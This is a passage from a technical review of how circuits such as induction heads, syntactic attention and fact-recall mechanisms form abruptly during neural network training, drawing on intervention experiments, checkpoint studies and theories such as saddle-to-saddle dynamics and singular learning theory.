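Gradient descent then changes a at the rate (1 − abc)·bc, so each part learns slowly while the others are weak. If all three start at 0.1, the rate for a is about 0.01. If a is 0.1 but b and c are already at 1, the rate is 0.9. The table shows the three numbers over time, all starting at 0.1, with time in arbitrary units. The last column gives the time one part needs when the other two are already at 1.

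| Value of each part | Product | Loss remaining | Time, all learning together | Time, one part alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.001 | 99.8% | 0 | 0 |
| 0.3 | 0.027 | 95% | 6.7 | 0.3 |
| 0.5 | 0.125 | 77% | 8.1 | 0.6 |
| 0.7 | 0.343 | 43% | 8.9 | 1.1 |
| 0.9 | 0.729 | 7% | 9.5 | 2.2 |

A part that learns alone learns fastest at the beginning and then levels off. When the three parts learn together, the loss barely falls for 6.7 units of time, then most of it disappears in the next 2.8. They start near a saddle point, where the loss is almost flat because no part helps without the others. A critic of developmental interpretability suspected this explanation in 2023, and it doesn't require a phase transition in the physicist's sense.

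Each part improves smoothly only when the others are supplied during training. In an ordinary run, the parts speed one another up, so each also improves abruptly. Singh and colleagues confirmed this by supplying perfect matching to checkpoints from normal training and measuring the loss, which tracked progress in copying. The loss fell abruptly, although copying had improved smoothly in the clamped run. Someone with only the checkpoints could have concluded that copying was itself made of several interacting parts.

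The toy model is mildly encouraging for detection. When each part has reached 0.3, the loss has fallen by only 5%, so measuring one part would give some warning. But an observer would need to know which part to measure.

In *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning*, Muşat, Pimentel and colleagues (2025) derived a similar division mathematically. They proved that, in a simplified two-layer transformer whose weights all start at zero, training moves the weights along only 19 directions. Three of these grow large, and they correspond to attending to the previous item, matching the query and outputting the label. When Muşat and colleagues removed the other 16, the induction head still formed, slightly sooner. They also proved that the three always emerge in a fixed order and that the total time the induction head takes to form grows with the square of the context length. The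 proof depends on idealised data, but their simulations matched the predicted timing.

### Many heads, and why ablation can mislead

In the full network of Singh and colleagues, all eight heads in the second layer behaved to some extent like induction heads. Deleting any one of the seven weaker heads made almost no difference, and deleting the strongest lowered accuracy by about one percentage point. When Singh and colleagues kept only the strongest head and deleted the other seven, accuracy was still about 98%. The seven weaker heads did equally well without the strongest. The heads add their contributions to the same answer, so each can make up for the loss of another, and deleting them one at a time can make them all seem unimportant.

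Barez and colleagues attribute the sharp change in these experiments to the combined effect of many heads that develop gradually. The clamping results suggest that it comes from the interaction of the three subcircuits instead. Networks with a single head in the second layer also went through a plateau and a jump, though later than networks with eight, so the jump does not require many heads.

Redundancy also makes ablations of larger models hard to interpret. *Reading Without a Reader* (2026) reports tests on eight small open language models, all with clear induction heads. Switching off the strongest induction head significantly reduced copying in three models from the OPT and Pythia families but had little effect in the GPT-2 models. Switching off the MLP in the same layer often reduced copying as much or more. The GPT-2 models may have had backup heads, or they may have relied less on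 induction heads. Deleting a single head cannot distinguish between these explanations.

Even a complete ablation would show only what the finished model depends on. The ability might have started with a different mechanism, or the circuit might have formed for another purpose. To find out, researchers have to prevent the circuit from forming and see whether the ability still appears.

### Removing the reward for copying

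Şahin, Feucht and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Learning Beyond Copying*, ran this test on a billion-parameter language model. They trained it on about 42 billion tokens but excluded a token from the loss if the model could have predicted it by copying what followed the same pair of tokens earlier. The excluded tokens, 31.7% of the total, remained in the model's input. They call the method Hapax, after the linguists' term for a word that occurs only once.

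The Hapax model was much worse at copying than the ordinary model. After 5,000 steps, it completed repeated random sequences with 13.3% accuracy, compared with 93.7% for the ordinary model. A control model that ignored the same number of randomly chosen tokens scored 93.5%, so learning from fewer tokens does not explain the difference. The Hapax model also had fewer and weaker induction heads, and its loss did not show the usual sudden change.

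Şahin and colleagues then tested 34 tasks whose answers the model has to produce from its own knowledge, such as continuing "Greece: Athens, China: Beijing, Egypt" with "Cairo". The two models scored about the same, with 20.6% for the ordinary model and 19.5% for Hapax. But in some tasks the right answer also appeared among the examples, where a model could copy it. Without these overlaps, the ordinary model scored 15.1% and the Hapax model 22.1%. The ability appeared at about the same time in both models.

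This undercuts the broad hypothesis of Olsson and colleagues. Their score mixes copying with other uses of context, and copying helps predict nearly a third of the tokens in the data. When Şahin and colleagues computed the score only on tokens that copying could not predict, the ordinary model showed no jump, and the two models did not differ significantly. The sudden rise in the original score was therefore mainly a rise in copying. Copying may still account for most in-context learning as Olsson and colleagues define it, since it lowers the loss on so many tokens, but this does not show that the same event gave the models their other in-context abilities.

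The Hapax model could still copy to some extent, so its weak induction heads may have been enough to support the other tasks. A stricter version, which also ignored near-copies, copied even less. With the overlaps removed, 26 tasks showed a significant difference, and the stricter version beat the ordinary model on 16 of them, though it did worse on the standard prompts. The main comparison used one random seed per model.

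Milder changes to the data can speed the circuit up or slow it down. *Patterning* (2026) reports that giving more weight to tokens in induction patterns made the heads form sooner and grow stronger, while the heads barely formed when those tokens were suppressed. The effect of extra weight also depends on its timing. *Influence Dynamics and Stagewise Data Attribution* (2025) reports measurements of how learning one induction pattern affects the loss on others. Early in training, the patterns interfered with one another, and extra weight on them delayed the circuit or stopped it from forming. Later, when the patterns had begun to help one another, extra weight in a short window made the induction score rise sharply. The measurements indicated in advance when the intervention would work.

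### A strategy that appears and then fades

In other experiments, in-context learning appears suddenly and later disappears. *Strategy Coopetition Explains the Emergence and Transience of In-Context Learning* (Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues, 2025) studied this in networks much like those of 2024. This time each of 12,800 characters kept one label throughout training, so the network had two ways to answer. It could find the matching image in the context and copy its label, as an induction circuit does, or it could remember the character's label from training and pick it out from the two labels in the context.

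Copying a label from the context and remembering it from training both give the right answer on the training examples. To tell the two strategies apart, Singh and colleagues swapped the two labels in the context, so that a network that copies would give the swapped label and one that remembers would give the original. Copying dominated first, both strategies coexisted between about 3 million and 20 million training examples, and memory eventually took over. This change would not have shown up in accuracy on ordinary examples, and neither would the switch from pizza to clock in modular addition.

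The network used the same second-layer induction heads before and after it switched strategies. In the first layer, heads stopped attending to the previous token and instead attended to their own position. Singh and colleagues put the final second layer into earlier checkpoints and found that this hardly changed behaviour after the initial plateau. When they held the first layer at an earlier checkpoint, the network kept behaving as it had at that checkpoint.

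This sharing helps copying to appear. Networks trained on data that only copying could solve went a long time without improving. They learned quickly once Singh and colleagues gave them a finished second layer from a network that had ended up relying on memory. That layer might still have carried traces of earlier copying, so the researchers repeated the test with layers from a network that had only learned to memorize. These also helped, but only if they came from a middle period of training, between about 10 million and 32 million examples. In a network where memory had fully developed, copying did not emerge. The strategies therefore help each other early in training and compete later.

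This history is hard to infer from a finished network. The memory strategy needs only one layer, but the trained networks depended heavily on both. When Singh and colleagues removed the first layer's contribution to the second layer's keys, accuracy fell from 98.7% to 57.5% (chance is 50%). The training experiments suggest how this dependence arose, which the ablation alone does not show.

Singh and colleagues summarised the account in a small mathematical model, which extends the product of three parts:

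L = (copying error + μ) × (memory error) + α‖a‖²‖d‖².

The copying error depends on the product of a, b and c, and the memory error on the product of d, b and c. The vectors b and c appear in both because they represent the shared second layer. The vector d has more entries than a and learns more slowly. Because of the constant μ, copying alone cannot bring the loss to zero, which gives memory a small permanent advantage. The last term penalises keeping both a and d, to represent two strategies that need the same first-layer heads. In simulations, copying appears first and memory later replaces it.

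If μ is zero, the faster strategy should stay. Singh and colleagues reasoned that copying was at a disadvantage because the image in the context was usually a different drawing of the character from the one in the question. When they made the two drawings identical, copying persisted. It also showed no sign of fading in a 12-layer transformer with MLPs, although in-context learning fades so slowly there that even the ordinary run had not lost it completely. The model was built to explain one run, but it correctly predicted the effect of a new intervention. It may also explain why the language models in *Natural Ungrokking* lose a rule while their data stays the same, since a slow strategy with a small advantage can take over late in training without any change in the data, but nobody has tested this in those models.

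### From small tasks to language models

The most detailed of these experiments use networks that perform a single task. Such experiments are harder to do in a language model, where the same heads serve many purposes, MLPs also contribute, and nobody knows the ideal activations for a circuit that matches meanings instead of exact tokens. Clamping activations can also disturb other computations unintentionally. When Singh and colleagues forced every first-layer head in their 2024 network to attend to the previous token, learning became much slower, probably because some of those heads had been contributing to copying.

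Hapax intervenes on the loss, so it doesn't need ideal activations and can be used on models with a billion parameters. But it is less precise, because it removes almost a third of the training signal and affects everything the model would have learned from it. Saved checkpoints take less compute to study and are available for much larger models, and measures of the loss landscape, such as the learning coefficient, can date the same transition without intervening in training.

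Every experiment in this section also started from a circuit that researchers had already described. They needed that description to decide what to clamp, which tokens to leave out and what to measure afterwards. These methods can therefore explain a jump in ability that researchers already know about, but cannot search for new ones.

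## What checkpoints of language models show before and after a jump

Saved checkpoints let researchers look inside a language model before, during and after a jump without retraining it. Pythia, a family of models released for this kind of work, has 154 checkpoints for each model size. Checkpoints show the order in which changes happened, but not whether an earlier change caused a later one, so the strongest studies combine them with an intervention.

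### Syntactic attention comes before grammar

In *Sudden Drops in the Loss*, Chen, Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues (2023) trained BERT-type models, which fill in hidden words using the text on both sides. Some attention heads in such models specialise in grammatical relations. In "The dog chased a small cat", one head might attend from "cat" to "small" and another from "cat" to "chased". Chen and colleagues call this specialisation syntactic attention structure.

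To measure the structure, they derived a grammatical analysis of each sentence from the heads' attention and computed the unlabeled attachment score, which is the share of words linked to the right grammatical parent. To measure the ability, they used BLiMP, a benchmark of sentence pairs such as "The cats sleep" and "The cats sleeps". A model gets a pair right if it scores the correct sentence higher, so random guessing gives 50% accuracy.

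To date a sudden rise in a curve f, they looked for the step t at which it bends upwards most sharply:

break(f, Δ) = the t that maximises [f(t + Δ) − f(t)] − [f(t) − f(t − Δ)].

This formula picks a step as the break in any curve, even a smooth one, so it doesn't test whether a break exists. In these runs, the breaks were easy to see. The loss fell steeply between 20,000 and 30,000 steps for every random seed. The attachment score rose sharply at the start of this fall, then levelled off while the loss kept falling. BLiMP accuracy soon began to rise sharply too. The breaks also appeared with continuous measures, so pass-or-fail scoring did not cause them.

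Even so, the two changes could share a cause, or the structure could be a by-product that the model never needs. Chen and colleagues therefore controlled the structure during training by adding a term to the loss:

L = prediction loss + λ Σ γ(i, j).

The sum runs over pairs of grammatically linked words, and γ(i, j) is the largest attention weight between the two. A positive λ penalises such attention, and a negative λ rewards it. After 100,000 steps, the averages over three seeds were:

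| Syntactic attention | Prediction loss | BLiMP | GLUE (language-understanding tasks) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left alone | 1.77 | 0.74 | 0.74 |
| Rewarded throughout | 2.39 | 0.74 | 0.59 |
| Penalised throughout | 2.02 | 0.67 | 0.69 |
| Penalised for the first 3,000 steps | 1.75 | 0.75 | 0.74 |

When the penalty was applied throughout training, neither sudden rise clearly occurred. This is good evidence that the grammatical jump depends on the structure. But the models still scored 0.67 on BLiMP, well above chance, so they learned part of the grammar in some other way. Extra syntactic attention also did not improve final grammar. The penalty blocks a direct route for information between related words, and this alone might have hurt grammar, whatever pattern the heads would otherwise have formed.

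The penalised models had their own early drop in loss, at about 6,000 steps, which Chen and colleagues attribute to a competing strategy. Ending the penalty before this drop helped slightly, though the advantage faded in longer runs. When the penalty lasted well past the drop, the syntactic structure never showed its usual sudden increase. Models did worst when the penalty ended during the drop. Intervening in the middle of a transition can therefore do more damage than making the same intervention before or after it.

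### A circuit for recalling facts forms during a plateau

In the BERT models, the loss fell visibly when the internal change occurred. *How do language models learn facts?* (Zucchet, Bornschein and colleagues, 2025) describes a circuit that forms while performance plateaus. The researchers trained transformers with 44 million parameters on biographies of invented people, each with a unique name and six attributes, such as a birthplace and an employer. The test biographies used sentences that the model had never seen for that person, so it could not succeed by repeating memorised text.

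The models first learned how common each attribute value was overall. If 100 birthplaces are equally common, a model that knows only this has a loss of about 4.6 on the birthplace. Performance then plateaued at the level of a model that knows nothing about individuals. After the plateau, the models began to learn who was born where. At the same time, they began to make confident, wrong predictions about people who were not in the training data.

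Earlier work showed how a trained model recalls such facts. Attention gathers the parts of a name at its last token, MLP layers add what the model has stored about that person, and a late attention layer retrieves the attribute needed to complete the sentence. Zucchet and colleagues argue that the plateau lasts until the model has learned this last step. Without it, the error on "Shanghai" sends little training signal back to the name, so the MLP layers can hardly learn which facts go with the person.

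To test this, they saved checkpoints from one run and then trained new networks from scratch, forcing each to use the attention patterns of one checkpoint throughout training. This resembles the clamping that Singh and colleagues used on induction circuits. The new networks learned faster with patterns from later in the plateau, and they had no plateau with patterns from after it. Patterns from steps 500 and 1,000 were worse than those of an untrained network. At that stage, the model attends to the words that indicate the type of attribute ("is a native of") and neglects the name, which is enough to learn the overall statistics.

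The experiment shows that attention learned during the plateau ends the plateau. The evidence that this attention belongs to the late fetching step is less direct. Throughout the plateau, attention to the name rose at the point where the model has to produce the attribute.

The plateau grew almost in proportion to the number of people in the data, possibly because a model needs to see the same person several times before it can learn that attributes belong to individuals. This repetition seems to matter mainly for learning where to attend, since new networks with ready-made attention had no plateau even though they had never seen any of the people. Uneven data shortened the plateau, and so did training on a small group of people first.

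This case is encouraging for detection because attention to names would have given a warning, while the loss gave none. But an observer would have needed to know to measure attention to names.

### Induction heads, attention sinks and the gaps between checkpoints

*When Do Attention Circuits Form?* (Xu, 2026) tracked induction heads and attention sinks through the training of larger models, without intervening in the training. Attention sinks are heads that put much of their attention on the first token of the text, whatever it is. A common explanation is that a head's attention weights have to sum to one, so when no token has useful information for the head, it puts its attention where it does little harm.

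The three models were Pythia 1B, OLMo 1B and OLMoE 1B-7B. OLMoE is a mixture-of-experts model, which uses about 1 billion of its 7 billion parameters for each token. Xu sampled at most ten checkpoints of each model and tested every head on random tokens containing the pattern A B … A. A head's induction selectivity is its attention from the second A to B, divided by what that attention would be if the head spread its attention evenly. Xu counted heads with a selectivity above 50 as induction heads. The table gives the number of training tokens at the first sampled checkpoint where each model reached a milestone.

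| Milestone | Pythia 1B | OLMo 1B | OLMoE 1B-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| At least three induction heads | 6 billion | 23 billion | 20 billion |
| 10% of all heads are sinks | 6 billion | 264 billion | 41 billion |
| 50% of all heads are sinks | 300 billion | 264 billion | 419 billion |

Xu concludes that induction heads formed 10 to 20 times earlier than attention sinks in the two OLMo models, which were trained on similar data, and that these are separate transitions. This is convincing for OLMo 1B, but for OLMoE the ratio is about 21 if the milestone is half of all heads becoming sinks and only about 2 if it is a tenth.

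Checkpoint spacing adds further uncertainty, because a milestone can fall anywhere between the checkpoint where it first shows and the one before. In OLMo 1B, the three induction heads were in place somewhere between 10 and 23 billion tokens, and sinks passed 50% between 117 and 264 billion. The induction heads certainly came first, but the sinks could have taken anywhere from 5 to 26 times as many tokens. OLMoE's first public checkpoint is at 20 billion tokens, so its induction heads may have formed much earlier than the table indicates. In Pythia, induction heads and the first 10% of sinks both appeared between about 1 and 6 billion tokens, so even their order is unknown.

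The spacing of checkpoints also affects how sudden a change looks. The share of sinks in OLMo 1B rose from 7% to 70% between neighbouring checkpoints, which Xu calls a sharp phase transition. Those checkpoints are 147 billion tokens apart, about half the length of Pythia's entire training, and a steady rise between them would have produced the same two numbers.

Xu also reports a possible early signal. For each head, the participation ratio measures over how many directions its output spreads across the test sequences:

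PR = exp(−Σ pᵢ log pᵢ),

where pᵢ is the share of the output's squared size that lies along direction i. It is 1 if every output lies along a single direction and 30 if the outputs spread evenly over 30. The strongest induction head in Pythia 1B developed as follows:

| Training tokens | Participation ratio | Induction selectivity |
|---|---|---|
| 0.13 billion | 2.6 | 1.0 |
| 0.54 billion | 27.4 | 0.2 |
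| 1.07 billion | 13.2 | 3.9 |
| 6.3 billion | 48.1 | 171.8 |
| 300 billion | 28.3 | 181.6 |

The participation ratio rose at 0.54 billion tokens, and the head's induction selectivity had passed 50 by 6.3 billion, which Xu describes as a twelvefold lead. The true lead may be much shorter, because in a separate calibration Xu found a head in Pythia that already had a selectivity of 125 at about 2 billion tokens. If this was the same head, the lead was at most about fourfold.

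For all ten induction heads that Xu checked across the three models, the ratio was high at or before the checkpoint where the head crossed the threshold. But Xu chose these heads because they belonged to the finished circuit, so the result doesn't show how often a high ratio is a false alarm. Attention sinks and general-purpose heads in the first two layers also have high ratios, often higher than those of induction heads. A rise in the ratio therefore suggests that a head is specialising, but doesn't show what it is specialising in.

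### Following features without a list of behaviours

All of these measurements began with a known structure, but a sparse autoencoder can find structure that nobody has specified. It is a small network trained to rebuild a model's activations from a large dictionary of features, using only a few at a time. Each feature is a direction in the model's activations and often represents something recognisable, such as plural nouns. Researchers work out its meaning afterwards by reading the texts that activate it most.

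Training a separate dictionary for every checkpoint makes it hard to follow a feature through time. As *Learning to Read Out* (2026) points out, dictionaries trained from different random seeds learn partly different features, so matching them is error-prone. A crosscoder avoids the matching by learning one dictionary for all checkpoints together. Ge, Shu and colleagues (2025), in *Evolution of Concepts in Language Model Pre-Training*, were, as far as they know, the first to use crosscoders to study training. For a token x with activations a_c(x) at checkpoint c, theirs computes

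f(x) = σ(Σ_c E_c a_c(x) + b)

â_c(x) = D_c f(x) + b_c.

The first line combines the activations from all checkpoints into one list of feature strengths, f(x), where the function σ sets weak ones to zero. The second line rebuilds each checkpoint's activations from that list, using the checkpoint's own set of directions, D_c. Training minimises the rebuilding error plus a penalty that grows with fᵢ(x)·‖D_c,i‖, the strength of feature i times the length of its direction at checkpoint c. If the model doesn't use a feature at some checkpoint, the penalty shrinks its direction there almost to zero. The direction's length across checkpoints therefore shows when the feature appeared and whether it lasted.

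Ge and colleagues applied this to a middle layer in each of two Pythia models, with 160 million and 6.9 billion parameters. They used 32 checkpoints, 20 of them from before step 10,000. To check that length is a fair measure, they trained simple classifiers to detect each feature at each checkpoint. The classifiers' errors fell as the length grew, with an average correlation of −0.87 between the two.

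Some features existed in the random starting network and gradually faded. Most others began to form around step 1,000, after about 2 billion tokens. Around the same step, the directions of most features turned until they were nearly perpendicular to their earlier directions. The loss had already fallen rapidly before then, while the model learned how often each token and each pair of neighbouring tokens occurs, so a large early improvement can happen without new features of this kind.

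After step 1,000, some features appeared abruptly and others grew slowly. In the larger model, features that respond to the previous token arose between about steps 1,000 and 5,000, and most induction features arose between steps 10,000 and 100,000. This order fits the way induction heads build on previous-token heads. But most of the induction features arose later than the induction heads in Xu's results, which were present in Pythia 1B by step 3,000. The models differ in size, and one result tracks features in a middle layer while the other tracks attention patterns, so the step at which induction appears depends partly on how it is measured.

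Ge and colleagues estimated how much each feature contributed to particular tasks, then deleted the top contributors. In sentences such as "The teachers near the desk are", the model has to match the verb to "teachers". Features for plural nouns appeared first, and features marking the phrase in between ("near the desk") came later. At checkpoints across training, removing a few tens of the top features disrupted performance, and keeping only a few tens largely preserved it. Random sets of the same size had far less effect. In a harder task, working out who received an object, the top features were necessary but not sufficient. Like other ablations, these deletions don't show whether the appearance of a feature caused the improvement.

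Crosscoders are useful for finding transitions because they don't require a test for each ability, but they also raise false alarms. Ge and colleagues found three features that responded to repeated text but were active in separate periods, each appearing and vanishing abruptly. The model had apparently refined one concept, which the crosscoder recorded as three separate features. Larger dictionaries made this splitting worse, though it mainly affected features that were active very often. Using half as many checkpoints left the overall pattern unchanged but made the dates less precise. More checkpoints require proportionately more memory and computation.

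The shared feature list is also learned from activations at every checkpoint, including the last. A feature's early growth may be visible only because the crosscoder was also trained on later checkpoints. To give a warning during training, researchers would have to retrain the crosscoder as checkpoints arrive and show that it detects the feature in time, which Ge and colleagues did not attempt.

### Circuits keep changing after the jump

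Crosscoders also reveal changes while test scores are flat. In *Crosscoding Through Time*, Bayazit, Mueller and Bosselut (2025) trained them on sets of three checkpoints from models with about a billion parameters. In Pythia 1B, accuracy at matching verbs to subjects rose from near chance to over 90% between 128 million and 4 billion training tokens, then stayed level until 286 billion. The researchers estimated how much removing each feature would hurt performance at each checkpoint, then divided each estimate by the feature's total across all three to get a score. A feature with scores of 0, 0 and 1 matters only at the last checkpoint.

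Many features were important at both 4 and 286 billion tokens, as the model's equal accuracy at those two points would suggest. Others mattered almost only at the end, such as a feature for prepositions that scored 0.00, 0.01 and 0.99 at 1, 4 and 286 billion tokens. The early model relied more on features for particular word fragments, and the late one on features for grammatical classes. Bayazit and colleagues estimated these scores with a gradient-based approximation instead of actually removing the features. They also used only three checkpoints, with long gaps between them. One feature for the fragment "man" scored 0.52, 0.01 and 0.46 at those checkpoints. It may have lost its role and regained it, or changed roles several times in the 282 billion tokens between the last two measurements.

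In language models with 70 million to 2.8 billion parameters, the attention heads that carry out a task also change over 300 billion tokens of training, while the overall algorithm stays the same. In Xu's three models, only about a third of the heads that passed the induction test either when the circuit first appeared or at the end of training passed it both times. OLMo 1B gained induction heads and lost none, but in the other two models, some of the strongest early heads stopped behaving like induction heads altogether.

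Whether a head still mattered depended on what it did next. Three heads in Pythia became attention sinks. Deleting them lowered accuracy on the copying test by 10 percentage points when the circuit formed, but made no measurable difference at the end. In OLMoE, one head's induction selectivity fell from 156 to 1, and the head began attending to the earlier occurrence of the current token. Deleting it still lowered accuracy on this artificial test by 3.1 points, from a baseline of only 4–5%. Xu argues that the head had moved to another step of the same computation. Only OLMoE had heads that changed in this way, and each model comes from a single training run. Still, a monitor that tracked the original heads would have reported that the circuit was breaking up, when part of it had only been reorganised.

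Other heads later switch to a different mechanism. Yin and Steinhardt (2025), in *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, compare induction heads with function-vector heads, whose output encodes the task that a prompt demonstrates. To find function-vector heads, they average a head's output over many prompts for one task, such as giving the opposite of a word, and insert this average into prompts with shuffled example answers. If the probability of the right answer recovers, the head carries information about the task.

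In 12 models with 70 million to 7 billion parameters, the strongest induction heads and the strongest function-vector heads hardly overlapped. Yin and Steinhardt deleted heads of each kind while sparing the top heads of the other. Deleting function-vector heads badly damaged the models' ability to learn tasks from a few examples. In models with more than a billion parameters, deleting induction heads did about as little harm as deleting random ones. Induction heads generally mattered more than function-vector heads for the score that Olsson and colleagues used, which compares the loss late and early in a text. This agrees with evidence from Şahin and colleagues that the sudden rise in that score is mainly a rise in copying.

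Across checkpoints, many function-vector heads began as induction heads, and their induction scores fell as the new function developed. Yin and Steinhardt never saw the reverse. They speculate that induction makes the more complex function-vector mechanism easier to learn. That would explain why the heads changed in only one direction, but the same pattern would appear if simple mechanisms tend to form first and free up heads later. The Hapax model learned tasks from examples at the usual time in training despite its weak induction heads, which suggests that strong induction heads are not a necessary stage.

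## Theories of why circuits form suddenly

Researchers can use checkpoints and altered training runs to date a jump and identify the parts behind it. A theory has to explain why small, steady changes to the weights produce a jump at all, and ideally predict when the next one will come. In saddle-to-saddle learning, training slows where the loss is nearly flat, because the weights the network needs are still tiny. In singular learning theory, the favored solution changes from a simple one to a more accurate and more complex one as data accumulates. In the conjunction account, several parts must, by chance, be in place at the same time. Researchers have tested all three theories, mostly in small models. The theories differ on what an observer could see before the jump.

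### Saddle-to-saddle learning

*Exact solutions to the nonlinear dynamics of learning* (Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli, 2013) studies a network simple enough to solve exactly. The network has two layers of weights with no nonlinear function between them, so its output is W₂W₁x. A single layer could compute the same function, but the second layer changes how the network learns, because the loss depends on a product of weights.

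They assumed squared error, very small training steps, and inputs that are uncorrelated and vary equally. The link between inputs and outputs then splits into separate patterns, called modes. Each mode has a strength s, which measures how strongly an input pattern predicts an output pattern. If the starting weights keep the modes from interfering with one another, two numbers describe each mode: its weight a into the hidden layer and its weight b out of it. The product ab has to reach s. Gradient descent on the error ½(s − ab)² gives

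da/dt = b(s − ab) and db/dt = a(s − ab).

Now let u = ab. By the product rule, u grows at the rate (a² + b²)(s − u). If a and b start out equal, they stay equal, so a² + b² = 2u and

du/dt = 2u(s − u).

While u is tiny, the rate is about 2su, so u grows exponentially from almost nothing. As u approaches s, the other factor brings the growth to a halt. The solution is an S-shaped curve,

u(t) = s·exp(2st) / (exp(2st) − 1 + s/u₀),

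where u₀ is the starting value. The mode reaches half its strength at time ln(s/u₀ − 1)/(2s), so stronger modes arrive sooner. The table follows two modes, with strengths 3 and 1, that both start at one millionth.

| Time | Strong mode (target 3) | Weak mode (target 1) | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 5.00 |
| 2 | 0.15 | 0.00 | 4.55 |
| 3 | 2.87 | 0.00 | 0.51 |
| 4 | 3.00 | 0.00 | 0.50 |
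| 5 | 3.00 | 0.02 | 0.48 |
| 6 | 3.00 | 0.14 | 0.37 |
| 7 | 3.00 | 0.55 | 0.10 |
| 8 | 3.00 | 0.90 | 0.01 |

The strong mode is half learned at time 2.5 and the weak one at 6.9. In between, the loss stays at about 0.5. The network is then near a saddle point, as in the three-part model that Singh and colleagues used for induction heads. The weights that would lower the loss further are still too small to do so.

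The weak mode grows throughout the plateau. Between times 3 and 4, it rises more than sevenfold, from 0.0004 to 0.003, while its share of the loss falls by only about 0.5%. Extrapolating exponential growth from those two measurements puts the mode at half strength at about time 6.6, which is close to the true value.

To test the formula, Saxe and colleagues trained networks on 32 items with 1,000 features each, generated from a branching tree. Linear networks that started from small random weights roughly followed the predicted curves, although the modes now competed and were learned somewhat later than predicted. A network with a nonlinear hidden layer behaved similarly, but Saxe and colleagues warned that this agreement probably depends on the task.

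Later theory extends this account to more realistic networks. Zhang, Saxe and Latham (2025), in *Saddle-to-Saddle Dynamics Explains A Simplicity Bias Across Neural Network Architectures*, prove that wherever training can come to rest in a narrow network, a wider network has points that compute the same function. These points are usually saddles in the wider network, so training can move from a solution that needs one unit (a neuron, convolutional kernel or attention head) to one that needs two, and so on, pausing at each.

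The cause of the pauses depends on the architecture. In linear networks, the strengths of the modes in the data determine the order in which they are learned. In a simplified attention layer, Zhang and colleagues trace the pauses to the random starting weights. Near zero, each weight in such a layer grows at a rate proportional to the product of two others, so a weight that starts at w₀ grows roughly as dw/dt = sw² and takes off after a time of about 1/(sw₀). Doubling a head's starting weights therefore halves the pause, whereas in a linear network it shortens the pause by only about 0.7/s, however long the pause is. The attention layer's sensitivity to its starting weights could help explain why runs that differ only in their seed gain the same ability at different times.

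It also affects where a warning could appear. *Focus and Dilution* (2026) analyses a small attention model stage by stage. In the first stage, the query and key weights stay about as small as they started, while the other weights quickly become organised around a single pattern. Someone monitoring only attention patterns would see no change at that stage.

All of this depends on small starting weights. With u₀ = 0.5 in the two-mode example, neither mode would have a plateau. *What Happens During the Loss Plateau?* (2025) notes that the results for transformers also need simplifications such as diagonal attention matrices. According to *Learning Neural Networks by Neuron Pursuit* (2025), nobody has established the saddle-to-saddle pattern over a whole training run in deeper networks. The theory is better established for the first plateau. *A Theory of Saddle Escape in Deep Nonlinear Networks*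 (2026) extends the analysis of that plateau from deep linear networks to networks with smooth nonlinearities.

### Singular learning theory

Saddle-to-saddle learning concerns delays on the way to a better solution. Singular learning theory concerns which solution the data favours, and it needs a measure of complexity. Take a solution with loss L, and let V(ε) be the volume of nearby weight settings whose loss exceeds L by less than ε. As ε shrinks, the volume shrinks as

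V(ε) ∝ ε^λ,

apart from logarithmic factors. The exponent λ is the learning coefficient. For a single weight w with loss w², the settings within ε lie between −√ε and √ε, so λ is 1/2. If the loss is w⁴, the valley is flatter and λ is 1/4. With two weights and a loss of w₁² + w₂², λ is 1, but if the loss ignores the second weight, λ falls back to 1/2. In a model where every weight matters in the ordinary way, λ is half the number of weights. In neural networks it is usually much lower, because many changes to the weights make no difference.

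The Bayesian posterior gives each setting a probability proportional to exp(−nL), times its prior probability, where n is the number of examples. Within one region, the settings that count are those whose loss is within about 1/n of the best. Their volume is proportional to n^(−λ), so the region's total probability is proportional to exp(−nL)·n^(−λ). The negative logarithm of this is the free energy,

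F ≈ nL + λ log n.

Watanabe proved the formula rigorously, with smaller correction terms. The region with the lowest free energy holds most of the probability. Because the first term grows faster than the second, accuracy eventually outweighs simplicity. Suppose a simple solution has a loss of 0.50 and a λ of 10, and a complex one has a loss of 0.49 and a λ of 50:

| Examples (n) | Free energy, simple solution | Free energy, complex solution |
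|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 5,092 | 5,361 |
| 42,600 | 21,407 | 21,407 |
| 100,000 | 50,115 | 49,576 |

The free energies of the two solutions cross at n ≈ 42,600 examples. The switch is abrupt because probabilities depend exponentially on free energy. If we ignore the correction terms, the complex solution's probability rises from 1% to 99% between roughly 42,100 and 43,100 examples.

In the formula, n is the number of examples, not training steps, and a training run follows a single path through the weights. Hoogland and colleagues acknowledged this gap between the formula and training. The run may stay near the simple solution long after the complex one has become more probable, and the formula does not give the speed of the change or the height of any barrier between the two solutions.

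Defenders of the theory accept that the Bayesian process is an idealised model of training. *Influence Dynamics and Stagewise Data Attribution* describes their approach as going "from SGD to Bayes and back again". They derive predictions from the Bayesian process and check them in networks trained in the ordinary way.

One such prediction concerns influence, meaning how much extra weight on one training example changes the loss on another. If the posterior is split between an old phase and a new one with probabilities p and 1 − p, the split adds a term to the influence proportional to

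p(1 − p) × (change in loss on example i) × (change in loss on example j).

Influence should peak during a transition, when the phases are equally likely, and most strongly for the examples on which the phases disagree most. A test of this prediction used a two-layer linear network of the kind Saxe and colleagues had solved. The network learned to tell animals from plants first, then mammals from birds, then dogs from cats. Training on "dog" helped with "sparrow" while the network was learning to separate animals from plants, but hurt once it began to separate mammals from birds. Influence peaked when the network started to learn a new level of distinctions. Retraining without "dog" changed the losses in a similar pattern, and leaving examples out briefly did the most damage at the peaks.

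The prediction held, but that doesn't show that the transitions were Bayesian. In this network, the transitions come from saddle points, and the same paper derives the influence curves directly from the growth of the modes. The result better supports the idea that quantities from the Bayesian theory can be useful measurements even when sudden changes in training have another cause.

### Circuits as conjunctions

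"A free energy is not a rate", as Dong (2026), in *The Kinetics of Training*, puts the objection. Dong's alternative borrows from the physics of nucleation, in which a crystal starts to grow only after enough molecules happen to line up. A circuit may likewise be useless until its last parts are in place together. If each missing part is in place with a probability of 1/10 in any one attempt, two parts coincide once in 100 attempts and four parts once in 10,000. Dong writes the rate at which a circuit forms as

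J = N × ν × σ(c) × exp(−βK) − D.

N is the number of free sites, such as attention heads not yet used for something else, and ν is how often an attempt occurs. The drive σ(c) depends on the concentration c of relevant data. K is the number of parts that still have to come together, β is the penalty for each, and D is the rate at which training breaks up partly formed circuits.

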